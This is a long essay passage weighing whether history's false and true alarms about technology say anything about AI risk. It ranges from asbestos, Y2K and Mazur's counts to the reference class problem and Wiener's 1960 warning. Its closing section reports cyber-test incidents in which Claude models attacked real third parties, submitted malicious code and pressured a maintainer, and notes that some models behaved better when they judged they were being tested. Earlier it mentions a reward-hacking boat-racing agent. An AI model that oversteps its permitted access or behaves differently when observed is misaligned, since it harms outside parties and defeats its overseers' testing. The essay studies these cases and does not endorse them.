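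Some selection works in the opposite direction, favoring warnings that proved right. Historians search for early warnings about asbestos because asbestos killed people, and they have little reason to look for factory inspectors who worried about a dust that turned out to be harmless. According to Hansen and Tickner, every case in the European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons* was one where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action, so someone who had read only that book could easily think that warnings always come true.

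### A worked example

Suppose people issued 100 warnings about new technologies, and 20 were right. A collector of old fears keeps all 80 wrong ones but, for the reasons above, leaves out 18 of the 20 right ones. Only 2 of the 82 warnings on the list, or 2.4 percent, are right, compared with 20 percent of all the warnings issued.

Checking the stories would not reveal this, since all 82 might be accurate. A longer list would not help either. If the collector had the same habits and 10,000 warnings to choose from, the list would have 8,200 entries, and the warning would have been right in 2.4 percent of them.

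Leaving things out is harmless if it affects both sides equally. A collector who also forgot nine in ten of the wrong warnings would have 2 right and 8 wrong, which gives the correct share of 20 percent. The damage comes from the difference between the two rates, and the effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds on the list = true odds × (chance of keeping a right warning ÷ chance of keeping a wrong one)

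The true odds of a warning being right are 1 to 4. A right warning is a tenth as likely as a wrong one to make the list, so the odds of a warning on the list being right are 1 to 40.

Someone who collects vindicated warnings from the same history has the opposite problem. If they keep all 20 warnings that came true and only 8 of the 80 that didn't, 71 percent of the warnings on their list came true.

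The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody knows the real share. It might be much lower, in which case the lists of foolish fears would be fairly accurate. But a reader who doesn't know how a list was compiled can't work out the true share from it.

### Warnings that were right

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Under a microscope its particles were sharp and jagged, like glass. In 1906 a French inspector, Denis Auribault, described about 50 deaths at a textile factory in Normandy that had started to spin asbestos. In 1930 a government study of 363 British asbestos workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them, and in two-thirds of those who had done the work for 20 years or more.

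The following year Britain made rules about dust in asbestos factories, but these did not protect the builders, shipyard workers and others who handled the finished product. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's report. Because the cancers take decades to appear, asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year in Britain, roughly three times as many as die on the roads.

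The warnings about leaded petrol came before most drivers had used it. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. By then, scientists had already warned the US Public Health Service that the exhaust could seriously endanger the public. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after suffering hallucinations and convulsions, and more than thirty others fell ill.

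The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the wider harm would develop slowly, and that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. At a government conference that May, a Standard Oil executive called the additive an apparent "gift of God" and argued that abandoning it because of fears would be wrong. The makers had suspended sales. A committee of experts tested 252 men and found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and asked for more research. The government left that research to the industry, and sales resumed in 1926.

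Henderson was right. In 1979 Herbert Needleman showed that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. He later co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*. The United States phased out leaded petrol for cars between the 1970s and 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. The average blood lead level of American children has fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1970s, partly because manufacturers also removed lead from paint and food cans.

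The warnings about radium came after people had begun to fall ill. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered it in 1898, and companies were soon selling it in tonics and luminous paint. Women in New Jersey who painted watch dials shaped their brushes with their lips. In 1924 a New York dentist described the ruined jaw of one of them, and in 1925 the local medical examiner, Harrison Martland, published evidence that the paint had made the women radioactive and was killing them. Their employer had already commissioned a Harvard investigation that blamed the radium, and had misled state officials about its findings. Eben Byers, an industrialist who drank about 1,400 bottles of radium water, died in 1932. Scientists later measured the radium in nearly 2,400 people, most of them former dial painters, and found 64 cases of bone cancer, all among the 264 people with the highest doses.

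People remember these cases because of the deaths, so they are no fairer a sample than the funny stories. Like Newport's examples, they show only that such alarms are not always wrong. But unlike the famous false alarms, most of these warnings came from people who had examined the dust, the workers or the bones.

### Ozone and the year 2000

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers said the theory was unproven. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production.

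The Antarctic hole still opens every spring, but the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2009 that action since 1987 had avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to slides presented to the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). These estimates depend on a guess about how many CFCs people would otherwise have used. In one simulation, use grows by 3 percent a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065. Slower growth would have done less damage. But scientists have measured the chlorine and watched the ozone disappear, so the chemistry is not in doubt.

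So this harm was prevented, at least in large part. Yet a 1994 book by three critics of environmentalism listed the destruction of the ozone layer as an exaggerated scare.

The year 2000 bug is a much harder case. Some people expected power stations, lifts and aircraft to fail at the same time, and they stored canned food and bottled water. Others expected only payroll and billing errors. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from about $200 billion to $500 billion, and almost nothing serious went wrong.

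John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had said beforehand that the danger was exaggerated, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence is that places that did little to prepare had no serious trouble. Italy's official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around the new year. Eastern Europe did almost nothing about the bug, and many small American firms made no preparations. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 35 percent of the failures to occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. No critical system failed then, so Quiggin thinks the evidence was clear months before 1 January 2000.

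He attributes the overspending to incentives. A manager who did nothing would face blame and probably a lawsuit if a system failed, while one who spent too much could always say that the repairs had worked. This is a good reason to be suspicious whenever people who ran a safety programme claim it prevented a disaster.

Like Quiggin, the computer scientist Ross Anderson doubted the danger in advance. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), he reported on the systems of Cambridge University, which has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. He published his reasons not to panic three weeks before the new year.

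Defenders of the repairs reply that the places that did little had help. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up by the United Nations and World Bank, pointed out that experts in 1996 expected repairs to cost a dollar or two per line of code, but that by 1999 automatic tools had cut this to a few cents. It added that the early starters had shown which equipment was safe to ignore. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies sent their corrections to customers worldwide, including those who had made no preparations of their own. Some reports of low spending were also unreliable. According to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, the £1.6 million quoted for Italy covered only the running costs of its co-ordinating body.

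Quiggin finds this unconvincing. Governments had said that organisations must check huge numbers of individual devices, and nobody could have done that for Italy from abroad. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, should not have waited and copied others if Italy could safely do so. Probably not everyone could wait, because somebody had to find the faults and write the corrections first. But that does not justify what English-speaking countries spent on checking microwave ovens.

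The date change in 2000 also caused more problems than it seemed to. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), listed late Medicare payments, double billing on credit cards and trouble with a spy satellite system. It noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported problems in many of them. The committee judged that the $100 billion Americans had spent was necessary. But it had supported the effort from the start, and it acknowledged that the lack of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

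Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, says that the question will never be settled, partly because hardly anyone did a serious evaluation. One programmer replied that his team had found faults in laboratory software that handled tests for millions of patients. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair, and the programmers who answered him accept that there was some overkill. The prediction that society would collapse was a false alarm. By late 1999, tests suggested that about one embedded chip in 100,000 would fail, rather than the two or three in a hundred that experts had earlier projected. The prediction that large payment and record systems would make damaging errors was sound, and programmers prevented most of that harm. A list of past warnings that gives the bug a single verdict will therefore be wrong about one of these predictions.

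### Counting the false alarms

Checking every alarm on a list that somebody else drew up is a better test than trading examples. The largest attempt, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), found four false alarms among 88 supposed scares. It gathered the cases by searching for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

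They then compared each case with the findings of international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Where there were none, they used the findings of national agencies or, if those were also missing, their own reading of the scientific journals. If expert panels disagreed, they usually did not accept the case as a false alarm. The table gives the totals from Hansen and Tickner's later list of all 88 cases.

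| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone loss; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones; herbicide on cranberries |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine; coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes |
| Avoiding the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
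| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu; saccharin; food irradiation; corn blight |

In the swine flu case, qualified experts made a serious mistake. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and several theories about flu cycles suggested that a pandemic was due. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when doctors noticed that it seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, in one or two people per 200,000. The flu never came back. Collectors of foolish fears rarely mention this episode, although it supports their argument better than the story about the flying uterus.

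Four false alarms out of 88 cases is 4.5 percent, but the share depends heavily on how the other categories are counted. The researchers decided whether the risk itself was real in 32 cases, and 4 of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false too, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35 percent. That is probably too high, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

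The method partly explains the large number of unsettled cases, since science can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. At that time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Many of the 32 may be harmless even though nobody can prove it. Hansen and Tickner would answer, correctly, that critics often mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

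Cox's objection to the criteria has some merit, because some of the 28 risks counted as real look doubtful. They include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which most food scientists consider safe at normal levels, and the contamination of Sydney's water supply in 1998. Authorities told millions of people in Sydney to boil their water, but doctors found no rise in illness, and the laboratory may have greatly overstated the number of parasites.

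Neither side in this dispute is neutral. Hansen and Tickner support the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a danger before the evidence is complete. They published their full list with the European Environment Agency, which also supports the principle. In *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the same volume, the agency blames much of the opposition to precaution on vested interests. On the other side, many of the 88 cases came from *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* by the American Council on Science and Health, which has taken money from food and chemical companies. When the European Environment Agency was preparing its first volume, it asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none that it considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might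 classify the cases differently, and they printed all their verdicts so that others can reassess them.

Critics picked these 88 cases because they looked false, so even a perfect classification of them would not give a base rate for warnings in general.

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, published by Resources for the Future, the sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample than the famous stories. He took 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971 from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. Lawless had chosen them because they were controversial, when the outcomes of many were still unknown. About thirty years after the last of them, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

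That makes 58 percent, though with so few cases the true rate for warnings of this kind could easily be anywhere from 40 to 75 percent. Mazur's verdicts are also open to argument. He counts the 1959 alarm over herbicide on cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner call it unsettled. His sample covers only health alarms that became news in America. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* names some of them, including oral contraceptives, mercury pollution, asbestos and X-rays. Mazur's study is still the best evidence against the idea that warnings about technology are nearly always wrong.

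Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those that came from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared alone were right more often than those that appeared amid many other health scares. Heavily publicised warnings were as likely to be right as quiet ones. Some true warnings lacked these signs. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* in 1962, had scientific training but was writing as a journalist, shortly after several other health scares.

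### The famine that did not come

People who distrust warnings have much stronger examples than the story about chickens that cannot sleep. In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and he expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. The CSIS commentary on AI quotes a similar claim from the *New Republic* in 1964 and cites claims from the early 1970s that the earth could not support 4 billion people. It now supports more than 8 billion, with more food per person than in the early 1970s. Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s, rather than hundreds of millions.

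Ehrlich's defenders could call this a prevented harm. Plant breeders such as Norman Borlaug developed high-yielding wheat and rice, and India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. Many of the work's funders feared famine, and Borlaug warned when he accepted the Nobel peace prize in 1970 that the gains were only temporary. But Ehrlich had written that nothing could prevent a large rise in the death rate, and the new wheat was already growing in India when his book came out. The danger of famine was real, but his forecast was wrong even if the people who acted get full credit for preventing it.

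An older warning about food was much better, because it identified both the problem and the solution. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades, because natural supplies of nitrogen fertiliser were limited. He urged chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber found a practical way to do this in 1909, a German factory was using it by 1913, and the process now helps to feed roughly half of humanity. Chemists also wanted nitrogen for explosives, so Crookes deserves only part of the credit.

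The fear of overpopulation itself caused harm. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about 8 million people, many of them under pressure or by force. Western forecasts of scarcity also influenced China's one-child policy, which led to forced abortions. These harms count against the view that it is always safer to heed a warning.

Ehrlich's most famous defeat shows how much a sample can matter. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. Their prices fell, and he lost. Economists later checked every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in most of them, though people often cite his loss as proof that those who predict scarcity are always wrong.

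The predictions of famine were not warnings about a new technology, so their relevance to AI depends on how broadly one defines the reference class. They do show that well-qualified scientists can be confidently wrong about a catastrophe, and few of the stories about railways or electric light show this as clearly.

### A dataset that nobody has built

Mazur's and Hansen's counts cover only health and the environment. Since 2023, people worried about AI have discussed a wider count of past predictions that a new technology would bring disaster to society, hoping it would help answer sceptics who say such predictions are always wrong. One version of the idea had a budget of up to $20,000 and a deadline of about two months.

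The most important variable would be whether several of the people developing the technology thought it dangerous. Another would be the rigour of the warning, meaning whether it could have withstood criticism at the time. With both, a researcher could separate the letter about the Wabash chickens from physicists' warnings about the atomic bomb. The year 2000 bug suggests also recording what people did in response, and recording each prediction separately when one warning contained several.

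As of December 2026, nobody seems to have built a dataset of past warnings that records whether each came true. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, keeps a partial list of warning signs from other industries. But the list contains events that campaigners used to press for regulation, rather than predictions, so it can't be used to estimate how often predictions fail.

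The list of past fears that technology would end the world may be short. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for such fears in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, from about the 1770s, and finds none. Benjamin Franklin saw at once that balloons would change war, but he hoped they would persuade rulers to give it up. If such fears are mostly recent, most entries on popular lists, such as those about novels or telephones, would not count as fears that technology would end the world.

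The people who proposed the dataset wanted it to win an argument, which is a reason to be careful about who chooses the cases. *The Doomers Were Right*, an essay by the blogger algon33, argues that many old warnings came true, but it has the same selection problem as collections of foolish fears. It leaves out the many dates on which preachers expected the world to end, and the people who thought the year 2000 bug would destroy civilisation. Some readers objected that picking warnings that came true is no better than picking ones that didn't. Others replied that the essay was answering people who treat warnings as always wrong, and that a few counterexamples are enough for that. Both points are fair, but the essay's title is a much broader claim.

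A researcher could avoid the problem by choosing cases with a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as taking every warning about a new invention that one newspaper printed in certain years. Mazur came close by borrowing Lawless's cases. The researcher would also have to write down what counts as a correct prediction before looking up the outcome. Otherwise two people could score the same warning about coffee houses differently, as Feifer and algon33 probably would.

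## Which past cases AI risk should be compared with

Even a complete record of past warnings would not give the probability that a warning about AI is right, because we would still have to decide which past warnings to count. Counting health warnings in post-war America gives Mazur's 58 percent, while counting predictions of the end of the world gives zero. Both counts could be accurate, and a warning about AI has something in common with the cases in each.

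### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so he should stay at home if we go by the first figure and move to Madeira if we go by the second.

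We could look at what happens to English people with consumption, but perhaps nobody has kept records of them. If the group is small, the share who benefit could be anything from none to all without contradicting either figure.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its name in a 1949 book on probability. One case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class to use. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This helps John Smith if the statistics exist, but two equally narrow classes, such as consumptive English smokers and consumptive English sailors, can still have different frequencies. If he keeps narrowing, he ends up with a class that contains only himself, which has no recorded outcome because he has not gone to Madeira yet.

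Many philosophers thought the reference class problem arose only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it troubles the other main theories as well. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still needs a reason to believe one number rather than another, and the versions of this view that avoid the problem do so by giving no such reason. Hájek's answer is that every probability is conditional. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and these don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell Smith which probability to act on.

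Data can help a forecaster who makes many predictions. Suppose two doctors use different reference classes to predict how thousands of patients will do in Madeira. Wherever they disagree about a large group, the results will show who was further off, and that doctor can correct the forecasts. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) develops this approach, which reduces the reference class problem over many predictions but does not solve it for a single case, such as the arrival of very capable AI.

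### Reference class tennis

An argument about AI risk can turn into reference class tennis, in which each person answers the other's class with one that favours their own conclusion. One says that AI is a new technology and that people always panic about new technologies. The other says that AI will be more like a new species, and that the arrival of a more capable species usually goes badly for the others. The first replies that this is a prediction of doom, and that such predictions have always failed. Each has chosen a class for the result it gives, so the base rate only reflects the opinion they started with.

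The outside view, which predicts how a case will go from how similar cases went, gained its good reputation where similar cases were easier to identify. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Kahneman had belonged to a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Nobody had to argue about which cases to compare it with, because there were plenty of other curriculum teams.

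*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, had heard it applied to reference classes, but also to extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He objected that all of these uses gain credibility from a method that researchers had tested, when most of them are something else. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to call it an "analogy" if the sample is small and the likeness weak.

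Kokotajlo did not object to reference classes, and his critics mostly wanted a milder version of his rule. One reviewer found the phrase useful and thought misuse was a poor reason to drop it, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy". The reviewer suggested asking people which meaning they intend. Another commenter kept both terms, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder rule very sensible but kept his own. Either way, a list of a dozen silly fears is an analogy by his standard, because the sample is small and its compilers chose the cases for their outcome.

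### Six comparisons

Writers have compared AI with at least six kinds of past case. The most developed comparison with an earlier technology is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which groups AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as they do of other tools, and that its effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. Factory owners, for example, began buying electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little until the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider AI important, but they object that both optimists and pessimists treat it as a separate species.

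Stuart Russell compares AI risk to the emergence of a more intelligent species. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes the "gorilla problem": the ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged millions of years ago, humans became more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide to do. Other people compare AI risk with weapons and diseases. In 2023, hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

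Hardly anyone has counted outcomes in these classes. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2024) counted known escapes of pathogens from laboratories. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues (2004) calculated the share of large-animal genera that died out on each continent from about 50,000 years ago, as humans spread.

| Class | Who compares AI with it | What it suggests | What people have counted |
|---|---|---|---|
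| Consumer and media technologies | Feifer; Orben, for children's media | The alarm will fade, and any harm will be modest or hard to measure | No count |
| General-purpose technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor | Accidents over decades, which people learn to limit | Electric shocks killed five to six Americans per million a year in the mid-1970s and about one now |
| Predictions of the end of the world | Lewis; Mueller | The warning is wrong | None has come true, though nobody could have recorded one that did |
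| Weapons and pathogens | Signatories of the 2023 statement | The danger is real and controls can reduce it | 16 laboratory escapes, 2000–2021 |
| Technologies whose own makers warned of disaster | People who proposed a dataset of warnings | The warning deserves more weight than most | No count |
| The arrival of a more capable species | Russell | The less capable lose control of their future | About a fifth of large-animal genera lost in Africa, nearly nine-tenths in Australia |

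The two figures for shocks and laboratory escapes count accidents, and the last one counts extinctions that nobody warned of, so none of them is the probability that a warning of disaster is right.

### Whether the causes are alike

"AI risk" covers several fears, including lost jobs, criminal use and harm to children. The most debated is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody meant to give them and people cannot stop them. A past case is a good guide to this fear if a similar chain of causes led to harm, or easily could have.

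Novels and radio serials are a poor guide to AI risk. They could do harm only through what people did after reading or listening, so their harmlessness is almost no evidence about the safety of a system that can itself send emails or run programs.

Electricity is a better match, because people built it into nearly everything and its accidents killed people. Each accident killed a lineman or a theatre audience, for example, and the survivors learned from it. If AI causes harm in this way, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations are reasonable. However, no electrical accident could have killed everyone, so there were always survivors who could make electricity safer.

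Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption also works better for hospitals and power stations than for AI companies, which can use their own models as soon as they have trained them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that outsiders' use of its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe compared with use inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's discussion of AI speeding up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research has bottlenecks too, since experiments take time and computing power.

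Past predictions of the end of the world came from very different reasoning than arguments about AI risk, often from arithmetic on dates in scripture. Their failure is evidence about the preachers who made them, but not about any particular hazard. These predictions do help explain why people find doom believable, which is mostly how Lewis uses them. None has come true, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Humanity's long survival does set a limit on some risks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used it to calculate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. That limit covers asteroids and volcanoes, but not new inventions.

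Pathogens resemble the AI people fear in that they copy themselves and nobody can recall them. Software can also spread this way. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread through perhaps 6,000 computers, a large part of the internet at the time, much faster than he had intended. But neither a pathogen nor Morris's program could plan, and a nuclear missile needs a person to launch it. These cases therefore fit criminal or military misuse of AI much better than they fit loss of control. Even for misuse the comparison is imperfect, because governments could guard nuclear material when few people needed it, whereas a great many people use AI.

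AI resembles some past technologies in that their makers also warned of disaster, though the harms have little in common. In June 1945 scientists on the atomic bomb project predicted that using the bomb without an international agreement would start an arms race, and it did. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned the same year that careless use would breed resistant bacteria, which now kill more than a million people a year. In 1974 Paul Berg and other biologists called for a pause in some of their own experiments on recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. The feared outbreaks never came, and regulators later relaxed the rules. Three famous cases can't show how often such warnings come true. Still, Mazur found that warnings from ordinary scientific research proved right more often than those from campaigners or officials, which suggests that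 the source of a warning matters.

The arrival of humans, a more capable species, is the closest match for loss of control, since they pursued their own ends and other animals could not stop them. But almost all of the evidence comes from this one species. The losses ranged from a fifth of genera to nine-tenths, and scientists still argue about how much climate contributed. The comparison is also imperfect because gorillas had no influence on how humans developed, whereas engineers choose how to train an AI system, can test it, and can usually switch it off. Andreessen also points out that evolution never shaped AI to struggle for survival, but a system without a survival instinct could still resist being switched off because that would prevent it from finishing a task.

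So the classes with many well-documented cases are the least like loss of control, and the class most like it has hardly any cases.

### An old alarm about AI itself

Old warnings about AI are one more set of cases. The best known is Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article adapted from a lecture he gave in December 1959. Wiener set out to refute the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His example was an IBM checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

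Wiener reasoned as follows:

1. A machine that changes its own strategy soon reaches decisions by steps that its designer does not follow.
2. Machines work much faster than people, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished.
3. A machine pursues its purpose as stated. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games could win on points and lose the country.
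4. If people cannot step in quickly enough, they must be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Norbert Wiener compared the problem of controlling intelligent machines to slavery. Masters wanted slaves who were both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He wrote that as machines improved, they were coming closer to the dominance that the novelist Samuel Butler had foretold in the nineteenth century.

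Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He said that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, only what people put into it comes out. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

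Pessimists Archive treats Wiener as the first "AI doomer" and says that his prophecies, like Butler's, did not come true. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) likewise wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears were largely unjustified. But Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, because he believed computers would always be severely limited. Wiener's worst mistake about computers was therefore to think that they could not store and process information, which became their main use.

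Some of his predictions were more accurate than others. He told the *New York Times* in 1949 that factories without workers could bring an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", but mass unemployment did not follow in the next three-quarters of a century. Something close to his bottle factory did happen. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. By then the firm had lost some $440 million, and it soon had to sell itself to a rival. Programs that follow the letter of an instruction but not its intent are also common. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

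Wiener's prediction that machines would come to dominate people was conditional. He said the danger would grow if machines came to operate "at a higher and higher psychological level". For decades they hardly did, so those decades neither confirmed nor refuted his warning. A reader of the Pessimists Archive article made much the same point in a comment, writing that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard it would be to build such machines, and that people are close to it only now.

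A warning with no date can never be proved wrong, which is a good reason not to count Wiener as vindicated. But we can check progress toward the condition he described. He reported that friends expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and in 1983, 23 years after his article, a computer called Belle earned the rank of master in the United States. Modern AI systems write software and prove theorems, so his condition is much closer to being met than it was when Samuel dismissed him.

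Samuel was right that the programmer's rules determined everything his program did. The same is true today in a sense, because engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network. But the training sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and writing the procedure does not mean the engineers know what the network will do. Wiener's argument never relied on a machine having a will. In a 1964 interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was "intellectual laziness", since people were so dazzled by the word "machine" that they did not know which decisions to leave to it. The genie was the more popular version of the worry. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), a feature in *Fortune* that October, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

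### What is supposed to set AI apart

People who think past fears of new technology are a poor guide to AI give three main reasons: some of the people warning about AI build it, AI systems act on their own, and these systems have already misbehaved.

Wiener's case weakens the first of these a little. He was a founder of the field and was already warning of the danger in 1960, so warnings from insiders are older than Boran's column on the alarm about AI suggests. But the industry's expert disagreed with him then, whereas in 2023 the heads of three leading companies signed the statement about extinction. Andreessen and Pitcher suspect them of seeking attention or investment. That may be true of some executives, but it is a weaker explanation for the academics who signed, or for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that year to speak freely about the risks. Berg and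 his fellow biologists are the better counterexample, because they were sincere experts on their own technology and the harm they feared did not occur.

Earlier machines generally did harm when someone misused them or when they broke. An AI agent can choose its own steps towards a goal and carry them out over hours, which is what Wiener was describing. Land mines and viruses also act without anyone present, so agents differ less from everything before them than people sometimes claim. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents bring new problems but think ordinary methods, such as limiting a system's access and monitoring what it does, can handle them.

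Most of the evidence for the third reason dates from 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute found that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, though no harm resulted.

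The model may have thought it was all an exercise. That explanation is stronger for four earlier cases, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real third parties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them anyway. It is a weaker excuse for Mythos 5, which attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

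The four cases have a known denominator, which is rare in this debate. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models at work for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out, and found no other case as bad. Serious break-ins were extremely rare among those transcripts, but in most of them the model had no opportunity to break into anything. The search could also have missed cases, since an earlier, narrower search missed one of the four and this one relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

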